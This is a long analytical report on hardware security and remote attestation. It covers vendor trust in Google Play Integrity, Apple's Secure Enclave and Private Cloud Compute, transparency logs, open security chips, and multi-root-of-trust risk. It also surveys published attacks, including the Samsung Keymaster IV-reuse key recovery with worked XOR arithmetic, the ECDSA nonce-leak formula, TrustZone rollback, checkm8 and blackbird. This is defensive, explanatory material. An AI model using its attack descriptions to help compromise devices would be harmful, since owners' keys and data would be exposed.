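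Many Android apps use Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced SafetyNet, to check that a phone is running an official version of Android. Stallman reports that this check makes some banking apps impossible to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android that aims for stronger security and privacy. This closely resembles Schoen's example of the bank and the browser, except that the customer can no longer pretend to be running the approved software.

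Google presents the service as a defence against fraud, cheating and tampering, and banks have good reasons to want one. Malware that controls the kernel can change what a banking app displays and sends. Some owners also modify apps to cheat. Few banks have the staff to assess every version of Android, and Google gives them a quick answer for a great many phones.

GrapheneOS's developers object that the check depends on Google's approval, so a secure operating system can fail it. They want banks to use Android Key Attestation directly. Its certificate includes the key that verified the operating system, so a bank could add GrapheneOS's key to its list and confirm that a phone was running an unmodified copy. The bank would have to maintain the list and would still rely on Google to certify the hardware, but it would decide for itself which operating systems to accept.

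In *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, Stallman proposes that users must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace. The Secure Enclave fails this test because Apple can replace sepOS and the owner can't. He also believes that people need a way to hide from a company what their computer is running.

GrapheneOS's argument is stronger than Stallman's for payments. A bank has good reason to check whether malware has altered a phone, and it could do so through direct attestation without excluding an operating system its customer has deliberately chosen. Stallman's position would protect the customer's freedom but leave the bank unable to detect a dishonest customer.

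A refusal is easy to notice because the app stops working, but the reason for it is harder to find out. A bank that receives only a failed result from Google may not know whether a criminal modified the phone or its owner installed a different operating system.

### Factory secrets and closed designs

A vendor, a supplier or a single employee might copy a secret at the factory, and the copy could stay hidden for years. The leaked Android keys show that secrets do leak from factories, although those were attestation keys, not the keys that encrypt a phone's data.

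An attacker with a copy of an iPhone's UID might be able to guess the passcode on other computers, avoiding the phone's limits on guesses. On recent models, the attacker would also have to extract the Secure Storage Component's secret key and salt.

Closed designs make such dangers harder to rule out. Schoen asked how owners could know that a security chip followed its published specification. He thought hidden functions were especially worrying in cryptographic hardware, which handles secrets and can leak them undetectably, for example inside an attestation certificate.

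ECDSA, the signature method in the TPM timing attacks, shows how such a leak could work. A dishonest chip could calculate k, which should be random, from a secret that its maker had kept. The maker would then need only one signature on a known message m to find the private key d:

d = (sk − H(m)) × r⁻¹ mod n

The signature would pass every test, and outsiders would see no pattern in it. There is no evidence that Apple or any TPM maker has done this. But testing a finished chip's signatures can't rule it out, so an outsider would have to inspect how the chip generates k.

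### The five powers compared

| Power | Who could use it | Would the user notice? | Would a relying party notice? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign new code for the protected part | Apple for the Secure Enclave; several companies for TrustZone; the TPM or processor maker for a TPM; a thief with the signing key | Probably not | Only by comparing measurements with a list it trusts independently | Keys bound to the old code, the owner's passcode, counters that software can't change |
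| Certify a false key | Apple, Google or a TPM maker; anyone with a leaked attestation key | No | Rarely, for example if one key appears in many places | Revocation, short-lived certificates, records of known devices |
| Revoke or refuse a device | Google or Apple, together with the services that rely on their answers | Yes, but perhaps not the reason | Yes, but perhaps not the reason | The relying party's freedom to use another check |
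| Keep or leak secrets at manufacture | The vendor, a supplier or a factory employee | No | Only after someone misuses the secret | Keys generated inside the chip; for a TPM's stored data, the owner's ability to replace the seed |
| Withhold the design | Every vendor that keeps part of its design private | Yes, but not what it hides | Yes, but not what it hides | Reverse engineering, certification, publication |

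### The vendors' replies

A vendor's reputation is a serious safeguard. Apple sells its phones partly on privacy and says that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. If someone proved otherwise, Apple could lose customers worldwide. The promise carries some weight because Apple publicly withdrew a feature in Britain and took criticism for doing so.

A vendor's concern for its reputation protects best against abuses that would be discovered, such as sending weakened software to every customer. It protects much less against a single false certificate or copied key. It may even lead the vendor to refuse more devices, since banks value a strict check and few customers are excluded.

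Vendors can also challenge government orders in court, as Apple has done against two governments. A challenge can delay an order, bring it to public attention and force officials to justify it. It helps most when a state needs the vendor to act, by signing code or issuing a certificate. Neither dispute has yet produced a final ruling on whether a government may compel Apple to give this kind of help. On a TrustZone phone, a government could approach whichever company had a suitable signing key and seemed least likely to resist. A lawsuit doesn't help if the vendor is willing to cooperate or a thief already has the key.

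Keys that the vendor can't read are a stronger answer, because they don't depend on how the company behaves later. If Apple never had a phone's UID, no court or dishonest employee can obtain it from Apple's records. This and the limits on replacement software are why the 2016 order would probably fail against a recent locked iPhone. But Apple could still certify a false key without knowing any phone's UID. Customers also have to trust Apple's description of how it makes the UID.

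The vendors' last reply is that they can repair flaws quickly, and that a company in full control can do it fastest. Google's replacement of factory keys shows how much a central vendor can change. But Intel took about twice as long as STMicroelectronics to fix the TPM timing flaws, and no update can repair a flaw in read-only start-up code.

The power that worries critics most, the vendor's ability to sign updates, is also needed to fix security flaws. A vendor that can sign a fix can also sign a harmful update, but a chip that accepts no updates keeps the flaws it shipped with, so removing the signing power would leave many owners less safe. It makes more sense to require the owner's consent for each update, as Apple does before new software can open old data, and to record every signed version in a public log.

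## The case for open designs and several roots of trust

A public log of signed software only helps if devices refuse to interact with software that isn't in it. Apple built such a system in 2024 for its AI servers. The idea is that customers shouldn't have to take a vendor's word. Either outsiders should be able to check what the vendor does, or deceiving customers should require more than one vendor. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes extending this transparency to the whole chain of trust.

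### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The server has to decrypt each request so the model can process it. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original servers use Apple chips with a Secure Enclave and run a cut-down version of Apple's operating systems. They have no remote shell that would let an administrator log in, and no general-purpose logging. The Secure Enclave makes new random storage keys at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

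A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for a server through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, offers a small group of them. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't pick servers for a particular person.
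3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the attested measurements in Apple's public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.
5. A server answers and deletes the data.

Step 3 limits Apple's power to sign new code in secret. Unlike the special version of iOS that the FBI wanted in 2016, a special version of the PCC software would have to appear in the log before phones would send it any data.

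### How a transparency log works

Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries a, b, c and d, the calculation is

left = H(H(a) || H(b))

right = H(H(c) || H(d))

root = H(left || right)

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and the left-hand value, and anyone can recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. Such a proof needs only 20 hashes for a log with a million entries, because each step up the tree halves the number of values. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, and a similar short proof shows that today's log is last month's log with new entries added.

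A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for researchers and another for selected phones. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual defence, in which outside "witnesses" check that a log has only grown and then countersign its root. A device can require those signatures. Apple forbids companies that run logs of website certificates from presenting conflicting views. It gives researchers a tool to check the consistency of its own PCC log, but the tool can expose a second log only if somebody compares what researchers see with what phones see.

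A release's presence in the log also does not show that the software is safe. Apple has promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A phone may therefore send data to a server whose software nobody outside Apple has yet examined. If the software turns out to be harmful, researchers will have proof of what Apple did, but the phone will already have sent the data.

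### What outsiders can check

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download a release, check it against the log, start it in a virtual machine and send it requests. The published images include sepOS and the iBoot boot loader in unencrypted form, a first for any Apple platform. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on a server, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any privileges the attacker chooses.

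Apple publishes every program in compiled form but releases the source code for only some, under a limited licence. The released source includes the program on the phone that enforces the log check. Compiled code is much harder to read, so outsiders can examine most of PCC only by reverse engineering.

Users also need a way to check that the published source matches the measured program, since a vendor could publish clean source and run something else. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one in the log. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze suggests publishing the compiler and its entire environment along with the source, so that others can rerun the build. In deeglaze's example, a component moves from version 1.0 to 1.1, and a customer without the source can't tell whether the update adds anything useful or only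 changes the version number.

The research environment uses a virtual Secure Enclave and an adapted kernel, so it can't reveal a flaw or hidden function in the real chip. It also can't show whether Apple certifies only genuine servers, and a falsely certified computer could claim to run any release in the log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design excellent but likewise objected that attestation offers users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

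Apple has tried to make a false certificate difficult to issue. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, several teams check the server again at the data centre, and an outside observer watches. *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report*, an accounting firm's audit of this process for the year to April 2026, gives a favourable opinion. Each server must pass five checks, which need the agreement of several people, before an offline authority signs its certificate. However, the audit didn't cover the AI service itself or the work of the three companies that guard some of the data centres. Under its opening notice, only a few named groups may rely on the report.

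The relay and the random choice of servers also make it harder for Apple or a government to use a false server to read a particular person's requests, because the server would receive requests from whoever happened to be assigned to it. These measures offer little protection against an attacker who would settle for a random sample of requests.

Google relied more heavily on an audit when it launched Private AI Compute, its service for private AI requests. The outside auditor, NCC Group (2025), approved the design of the first release but listed limits on how much of several components it had covered. Google promised more attestation later. An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors examined it, whereas Apple's phones repeat the log check before they send data, so Apple's approach seems clearly better, even though both companies still certify their own hardware.

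### Apple's requests on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers handle the most demanding requests, such as those where a model uses tools. Apple's newest models also build on the technology behind Google's Gemini models.

The hardware comes from three companies. Intel's TDX technology isolates virtual machines on the main processor, Nvidia's graphics processors protect the data they work on, and Google's Titan chip checks the server's start-up. Because Apple can't rely on its own silicon here, it requires the software attestation for any component that could leak user data to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google server in the system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next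 era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple wrote an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines, so outsiders can inspect that too.

Apple alone decides which PCC software its devices accept, whoever owns the server. The second root of trust protects Apple and its customers from a dishonest hardware company, but it does not protect the customers from Apple.

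Not all of this was in place at launch. Apple said the protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview and promised an updated security guide later in 2026. In the Apple forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked what would show users where a request had been processed, a question the June announcement doesn't address.

### Open hardware

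OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the design of the security hardware itself. Google launched OpenTitan in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, manages it. OpenTitan is the design of a complete security chip that could do the job of a discrete TPM or a Titan. The project publishes the circuit descriptions, start-up code, firmware and tests under a licence that lets any company make the chip. Nuvoton, which also makes TPMs, produces the first commercial version.

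Caliptra is a smaller block that chipmakers build into a processor or graphics chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022. It measures the first firmware that the larger chip loads and signs attestations about it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes an architecture that includes both Caliptra and Titan. Caliptra gives each chip package a unique identity, while Titan sits in the path to the memory that holds the server's start-up code.

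OpenTitan and Caliptra both let the hardware's owner hold some of the signing keys. On an OpenTitan chip, the chip's supplier signs the first replaceable code, and the owner signs what runs after it. A new owner can install new keys. In Caliptra, the chipmaker signs the firmware, and the owner can also require its own signature. If it does, a harmful update that a government forced the chipmaker to sign would not run unless the owner signed it too.

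Caliptra also partly protects against the copying of factory secrets. After delivery, the owner can add random data, which the chip combines with its factory secret to make a second identity key. Somebody who copied only the factory secret can't reproduce that key. The owner has to record the genuine key and accept no other, because somebody with the copied secret could still certify a false one.

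In a data centre, though, the owner is usually the cloud company. A customer who rents a server gains protection against the chipmaker but not against the cloud company, which now has more control. Giving phone owners the same keys would meet Stallman's demand that users be able to replace whatever the vendor can replace, but a bank would have to decide whether to accept software that its customer had signed.

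Publishing a design lets anyone look for mistakes, such as the unclear passage in the TPM specification or a signature routine that takes a variable amount of time. But publication doesn't show that a particular chip matches the design. Someone could make a change when software tools turn the published description into a layout, when other companies add memory and analogue parts that are often confidential, or when a factory turns the layout into silicon.

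Hardware has no equivalent of a reproducible build. A chip can hash its firmware but not its own circuits, and a chip with a hidden function would report whatever its maker had built it to report. Engineers can slice a chip open and photograph the layers, but this destroys the chip and cannot prove that the next one is the same. The photographs may also miss a change. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes how to weaken a random number generator by altering only the impurities that set the silicon's electrical behaviour, which leaves all the visible wiring as designed.

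Buyers of an open chip must therefore still trust its maker and the factory. But they don't depend on one supplier for the design, and a second company can make a compatible chip without permission.

### Who checks the evidence

Even an accurate attestation is of little use if the customer has to rely on a company with a stake in the result to verify it. Google Cloud operates the servers that host its confidential virtual machines and also runs a verifier for those machines. According to Google Cloud, this service collects the evidence, compares it with approved values and Google's internal security policies, and signs the result.

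Customers can separate these roles. In April 2025 Intel began a private preview in which its verification service checks virtual machines on Google Cloud. Intel describes the service as an independent verifier, and it is independent of Google. But those machines use Intel's TDX, so Intel both certifies the chip and decides whether the evidence is good.

Arm started Veraison, an open-source project for building verifiers, and the Confidential Computing Consortium now hosts it. A bank could run Veraison on its own computers instead of relying on someone else's verifier. It could choose which certificates and expected measurements to accept, and check evidence from several kinds of hardware with one system. It could get those measurements from the vendor or work them out by compiling the published source.

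The bank still needs the vendor's root certificate, and Veraison can't detect a key that the vendor has wrongly certified. Veraison also has to parse every vendor's format. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* says the group has asked the British government to help standardise attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia. Common formats would make it easier to require evidence from two vendors.

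### The arithmetic of two roots

Suppose that an attacker manages to forge the evidence of any given root of trust with a probability of 1% a year, and that the roots fail independently. A verifier that requires valid evidence from two roots is then deceived with a probability of at most

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If each root is also unavailable 1% of the time, because of an expired certificate or a broken server, the pair fails whenever either one does:

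1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 2%.

The second root makes forgery a hundred times less likely and roughly doubles the downtime. A verifier that accepts any two roots out of three reduces the probability of each failure to about 0.03%, but it needs a third supplier. Any given pair of roots has a 0.01% chance of both being forged and the same chance of both being down, and there are three such pairs.

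| What the verifier requires | Deceived in a year | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One root | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two roots | 0.01% | 2% |
| Either of two roots | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three roots | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The figures are invented, and they assume that both roots attest to the same component. If Intel's attestation covers the main processor and Nvidia's covers the graphics processor, an attacker who wants the data may need to forge only one of them, since the data pass through both chips. This arrangement exposes the customer to the risk in the third row. Apple's rule for PCC is better because it applies two roots to a single component. The two attestations must also be linked to the same machine, for example by having one chip sign the other's key. Otherwise an attacker could combine a false attestation from one server with a genuine one from another.

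The bigger problem is independence. Say that one fifth of each root's yearly risk, or 0.2%, comes from an event that breaks both together. The chance of deceiving the pair is then about

0.2% + (0.8% × 0.8%) ≈ 0.21%,

which is about 20 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Buying a second root would cut the risk by a factor of five, not a hundred.

Such events are easy to imagine. Competing chip companies often use the same factory, so one dishonest employee there could affect several of them. Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so one government could put pressure on them all. Processors from rival makers use the same standard memory chips, and a physical attack on the memory can work against more than one of them. Open designs can also create a shared weakness. If AMD and Nvidia both build in Caliptra, a flaw in Caliptra may affect both.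 Two different names on the certificates therefore don't show that the roots are independent, and a customer who wants independent roots should ask where each company makes its chips, which laws it must obey and whose code it has copied.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of computation lets a customer verify a result without trusting the chip that produced it. The company running a language model first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from applying the committed weights to the given input. The customer checks the proof with ordinary software. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

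To cheat, the company would have to break the mathematics or find a mistake in the proof software. A false certificate, a copied factory key or a processor fault wouldn't help, because the proof for a wrong answer would fail. In this respect, a proof is far stronger than attestation.

The proof guarantees less than a TEE in other ways. The company running the model usually sees the customer's prompt, so the proof doesn't replace memory isolation. It also can't show that the input was true or that the model was well behaved.

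Proving that a model ran correctly is still very slow. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) reports proving a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, well over a hundred times faster than two earlier systems. But GPT-2 is a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, and a laptop can run it in a fraction of a second. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports just under 15 minutes per proof. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger would need about a day per proof. Newer methods may be faster, but both of these are far too slow for an agent that calls a model hundreds of times in an afternoon.

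Checking only a random sample of answers would reduce the work. If the customer demands a proof for one answer in a hundred, chosen after the company has committed to them all, a company that falsifies 300 answers has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of escaping detection, compared with 99% if it falsifies only one. Sampling therefore suits a customer who suspects the company of quietly substituting a cheaper model, but it would hardly protect a single large payment.

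Other cryptographic methods also keep the prompt secret. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data, and multi-party computation splits the data among several servers so that no single server has all of it. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) put the overhead of both at a hundred to ten thousand times that of ordinary computation, which they consider impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. So for now, a customer who wants to use a large model privately on someone else's server has to trust hardware.

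### The vendors' objections

Vendors can fairly object that adding roots of trust costs money. A second security chip takes space and needs testing, as ARM argued in 2009, and each supplier's evidence needs a verifier that understands it. Cost is a good reason to leave a second root out of a cheap phone, but a weaker one in a data centre, where each server is already expensive and handles many people's requests. Open designs such as Caliptra also let companies share the engineering.

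Apple's argument for keeping the Secure Enclave small also counts against adding a second root of trust, but whether a second root adds danger depends on what it can access. A second processor with access to memory could leak a user's prompt, while a separate chip that only signs measurements never receives the prompt. Publishing code helps attackers find flaws, but closed products can be attacked too, as the timing attack on STMicroelectronics' TPM showed.

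Slower repair is the objection I would expect customers to feel first, were the report in the first person.

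## Has the isolation held under attack?

Quick repairs matter because all of these designs have needed them. Researchers have taken over a phone's secure world from an ordinary app, run their own code in older Secure Enclaves, and copied attestation keys out of fully updated servers. Some of these attacks need only malware, while others need a device wired into a server's memory slot, so they don't count equally against the vendors' promises.

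### Bugs in TrustZone's secure world

*Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) covers 207 reports of flaws from 2013 to mid-2018. The reports concerned secure-world software from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which maintained OP-TEE. They came from public databases, vendors' bulletins, research papers and OP-TEE's source code. The researchers also reverse-engineered some of the firmware. They assumed the attacker already controlled Android or at least an app on the phone.

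Of these flaws, 124 were in the public CVE catalogue with a severity score. The researchers rated 53 as critical and 27 as severe, or 65% in total. The share for the Linux kernel, which secure-world code is supposed to be safer than, was 30% over the same period. Qualcomm accounted for 52 of the 53 critical flaws. Without Qualcomm, 9 of the remaining 32 flaws were critical or severe, and that share of 28% is about the same as for Linux. Cerdeira and colleagues warn that Qualcomm may simply have reported its bugs more diligently.

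The kinds of flaw are more informative than the severity scores. The study sorted 187 reports of programming errors as follows.

| Kind of error | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input in trusted applications | 62 | 33% |
| Unchecked input in the trusted operating system's kernel | 52 | 28% |
| Unchecked input in the monitor or boot loader | 7 | 4% |
| Faulty memory protection | 32 | 17% |
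| Faulty security routines or peripheral settings | 19 | 10% |
| Programs interfering with one another | 11 | 6% |
| Leaks through timing and similar side effects | 4 | 2% |

Nearly two thirds of the bugs are failures to check input. For example, the normal world sends a request containing a memory address, and the secure code uses the address without checking that it is safe. TrustZone's hardware filters can't stop this because the request arrives through the channel that the two worlds are meant to use, and the secure code itself carries out the harmful operation.

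A series of published exploits let an ordinary Android app take control of Qualcomm's trusted kernel through Widevine, a trusted application that protects films from copying. An attacker who controlled that kernel could extract keys and break Android's disk encryption. An attacker could also use Widevine to compromise the Android kernel, because Qualcomm let every trusted application read and change any of Android's memory. Trustonic gave only certain drivers this access.

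Ordinary operating systems make such bugs harder to exploit by placing code at unpredictable addresses. None of the five systems did this for its trusted kernel. Qualcomm did it for trusted applications, but with only about 9 bits of randomness, or roughly 512 possible positions. Attackers also had a lot of code to target. Widevine alone accepted 70 different commands, and the secure-world software on one Google phone came to more than 4 MB.

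Vendors could fix most of these bugs with software updates, and they may have added the missing defences since 2018. However, an update helps only if the phone also stops accepting the old software.

### Why old, vulnerable versions still load

A signature shows who approved a program, and it stays valid after somebody finds a bug in the program. Most phones keep their trusted applications as files in Android's storage, and the secure world checks the signature each time it loads one. An attacker who controls Android can therefore supply an old version with a known bug, and it will pass the signature check.

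The usual defence is a version counter in storage that Android can't alter. If a trusted application's version number is lower than the counter, the secure world doesn't load it. If the number is higher, the secure world raises the counter to match. This works only if the vendor increases the version number whenever it fixes a serious bug.

In 2024 Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA*, examined 35,541 trusted applications from the firmware of 51 phone models. The models came from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together sold over 65% of Android phones. They matched the applications with 37 publicly known vulnerabilities. In 29 of the 51 models, the newest firmware would still accept at least one vulnerable version of a trusted application.

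They then tried the attack on real phones with the latest updates, after giving themselves control of Android. On a Samsung S9, a Samsung S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, they loaded all 21 of the vulnerable applications they had identified and made 15 of them crash, a sign that the old bugs were still exploitable. On the S10 and the Redmi, they also took control of what a trusted application executed, even though both phones would have appeared fully patched to their owners.

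The other 22 models were not necessarily safe. A Redmi Note 11, which had no published flaws in its trusted applications, also loaded every old version that the researchers tried.

Some of these failures were design flaws. BeanPod, a trusted operating system on some phones with MediaTek chips, had no version number in its file format. In other cases the counter existed but the phone maker never used it. Samsung was the only one of the five that used the counter, and for years it did so inconsistently. It raised the counter after a critical bug in Widevine on its A10 phone but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which shared the code. This may have been worse than doing nothing for owners of the other three, because attackers can see from a raised counter which application had a serious bug.

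The shared architecture makes coordination harder. MediaTek supplied 14 trusted applications that Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi all used, so a phone maker that raised its counters could expose the customers of one that had not. Google has avoided this problem on its phones since the Pixel 6 by accepting trusted applications only as part of the complete signed firmware, which prevents other companies from adding theirs later.

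Samsung told the researchers that models released after the S22 have rollback protection, but that it can't add the protection to the vulnerable models they had reported. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied when the study appeared. Apple's software-bound keys give some protection against rollback even without a counter.

### How Samsung's wrapped keys leaked

Samsung's Keymaster shows that secure-world code can check its input, keep its memory isolated and still expose the keys. Keymaster does the same job as KeyMint and encrypts each app's key with a key that only the phone's secure hardware can derive.

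*Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) describes reverse-engineering Keymaster in 26 firmware versions for Samsung's S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21 phones. Samsung used AES-GCM, a standard and widely trusted encryption method. AES-GCM takes a secret key and an initialisation value (IV) and produces a long stream of random-looking bits. It combines this stream with the data using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. The IV can be public, but each encryption under the same key needs a different one.

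Suppose that Keymaster wraps two keys, A and B, with the same stream S:

wrapped A = A ⊕ S

wrapped B = B ⊕ S

Combining the two wrapped keys cancels out S, because any value XORed with itself is zero. An attacker who already knows B can therefore calculate

A = wrapped A ⊕ wrapped B ⊕ B

A four-bit example shows the effect.

| Value | Bits | Does the attacker know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stream S | 1011 | No |
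| Key A | 0110 | No |
| Key B | 1100 | Yes |
| Wrapped A | 1101 | Yes |
| Wrapped B | 0111 | Yes |
| Wrapped A ⊕ wrapped B ⊕ B | 0110 | Yes, and it equals key A |

The attacker never learns the secret hardware key and doesn't need it.

On the S9, Keymaster allowed this because it let the normal world choose the IV and derived the wrapping key partly from values that the normal world supplied, so the same values produced the same wrapping key. Malware with enough privileges in Android, even without control of the kernel, could have Keymaster wrap a key the malware had chosen, using the same wrapping key and IV as for a victim's key.

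The S10 and later phones mixed a fresh random number from the secure world into each wrapping key, so every key was different and repeating the IV did no harm. But Samsung had left the code for an older format in Keymaster, apparently without using it, and the normal world could still request that format. The researchers requested it on the S10 and S21, and the first attack worked again.

On the newer phones, this downgrade exposed only keys that Keymaster created after the malware arrived, since earlier ones were already in the safer format. A key in the old format, however, kept that format even when Keymaster re-encrypted it after a firmware update.

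Shakevsky and colleagues estimated that the flaws affected over 100 million devices. They reported the S9 flaw in May 2021, and Samsung's August patch stopped the normal world from choosing the IV. They reported the downgrade in July, and Samsung removed the old format in October.

The consequences reached servers as well as phones. FIDO2 WebAuthn is a login standard that replaces passwords with keys. When a user registers, the phone creates a key pair and sends the website the public key, with an attestation that the private key is in secure hardware. At each later login, the phone signs a random challenge, normally after the user approves it with a fingerprint or similar check.

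The researchers forced a Samsung S10 to wrap the new login key in the old, weak format, recovered the private key, and logged in to a demonstration server without the phone's Keymaster or the user's approval. An attacker could do this from another device. Everything in the attestation was true, since Keymaster had generated the key inside TrustZone. But the attestation didn't include the wrapping method, so the server couldn't refuse keys in the weak format.

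A separate security chip alone would not have prevented this. The S20 and S21 had one, but Shakevsky and colleagues considered both phones vulnerable because they used the same cryptographic design.

Reusing an IV with AES-GCM is a well-known mistake, and a specialist who read the design would probably have looked for it early. But Samsung had not published the design, so few outsiders could read it. The phones had a security certificate despite the flaw. Huawei made a worse mistake in an earlier system. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, other researchers found that the system protected keys with fixed values in its code, which gave the keys no hardware protection.

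In a conference presentation, Shakevsky and colleagues concluded that an open standard could have avoided all of these issues. This is a little too strong, since the unclear passage in the TPM standard went unreported for years. But vendors gain very little by inventing undocumented ways to wrap keys, and their customers lose the chance that someone else will find the mistake first.

### Flaws in Apple's start-up code

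Much of what outsiders know about the Secure Enclave comes from a talk that Tarjei Mandt, Mathew Solnik and David Wang gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2016. They had used reverse engineering to work out how the Enclave starts and exchanges messages with the main processor, and they presented these findings without exposing anyone's keys.

According to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), Apple designed the Secure Enclave assuming that someone might break the main processor's Boot ROM. For example, if an attacker switched a phone out of its normal production mode, the Secure Enclave would change its UID key, making the owner's data permanently unreadable.

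That assumption proved wise in September 2019, when a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit that runs an attacker's code in the Boot ROM of the main processor. It works on chips from the A5 to the A11, which covers iPhones from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the US vulnerability centre CERT/CC, explain that the attacker must have the device, connect it to a computer and put it in DFU mode. A restart removes any changes. They add that without the passcode or fingerprint, the attacker still can't access information that the Secure Enclave protects.

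Apple could not repair the affected phones. An update can change only the software that loads after the Boot ROM, and by then the attacker has control and can alter or skip that software. Hatleback and colleagues knew of no complete solution except a new device.

Trail of Bits thought in 2019 that companies that unlock phones for the police would need a second flaw to get past the Secure Enclave. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* describes such a flaw, found soon afterwards, in the Secure Enclave's own Boot ROM on the A8, A9, A10 and T2 chips. The Boot ROM code misreads a setting that attackers can control, which lets them run unsigned code in the Secure Enclave. The attack works only after an exploit such as checkm8 has taken over the main processor's start-up.

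The isolation was breached on Macs with a T2 chip. An attempt to decrypt data in DFU mode normally causes a fatal error on these Macs, according to ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability*. But researchers at the company Iron Peak showed that an attacker could combine two flaws to take over the chip.

On an iPhone with one of these chips, the attacker could presumably also remove the delays between passcode guesses. Each guess would still have to go through the phone's own chip, so a long password might take years to guess, but a six-digit code would not take long. CERT/CC's assurance about the Secure Enclave is therefore too optimistic for the A8, A9 and A10. Apple can't fix this flaw with an update either, and these chips are too old to have the Boot Monitor.

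The Hacker News (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, another exploit for the main processor's Boot ROM. It works on two Apple Watch chips and on the A12 and A13, which are used in phones including the iPhone XS, XR and 11 and the second iPhone SE. As with checkm8, the attacker needs the device in DFU mode and connected by cable, this time to a special circuit board. The exploit takes less than two seconds and lets the attacker start the phone with unsigned software.

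The cause is a flaw in a USB controller from another company, Synopsys, which can be made to write outside its own area of memory. Apple's chips have a unit that should confine such writes, but on the A12 and A13 the Boot ROM leaves it in a mode that lets everything through. The older A11 is unaffected because its USB software resets the controller's position after every message, and the A14 and later chips appear to set up the confining unit correctly. The flaw counts against the argument that a single designer leaves the fewest gaps, since even Apple builds on other companies' parts, although Apple also had the means to contain the fault.

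Paradigm Shift did not break the Secure Enclave. 9to5Mac quotes the group as saying that usbliter8 "doesn't affect SEP [the Secure Enclave Processor] itself" but opens wider routes for attacking it. The earlier flaws followed this pattern, with a break in the main processor first and a way into the Secure Enclave later. If somebody found such a flaw in the Secure Enclave, an A12 device would be the more exposed of the two because it has no Boot Monitor.

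*Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the security company Calif took full control of iOS, the main operating system, on an iPhone 18 Pro in October 2026. Calif bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement, the hardware defence against memory bugs that Apple introduced with the A19, and kept control after a restart. Apple fixed most of the flaws in iOS 27.2 on 26 October. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad adds that a phone Calif had already taken over remained under its control after the update, though this doesn't show that the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2.

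The Secure Enclave is supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, so the jailbreak alone doesn't count against it. Outsiders can't judge how far the attack reaches until Calif publishes the technical details. Software that finds bugs is also improving. Calif has said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped it build an attack on the same defence in Macs in under a week, and in its iOS 27.2 notes, Apple credits Anthropic's researchers with three fixes and OpenAI with four.

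Older phones also wait longer for fixes to flaws that Apple can repair. On 28 September Apple fixed a separate flaw that attackers may already have used against particular people, but the iPhone XS and XR didn't get the fix until four weeks later. These phones use the A12 chip, so they also have the Boot ROM flaw that no update can remove.

### Reading a server's memory

In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory encryption that protects confidential virtual machines on current Intel and AMD servers. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000.

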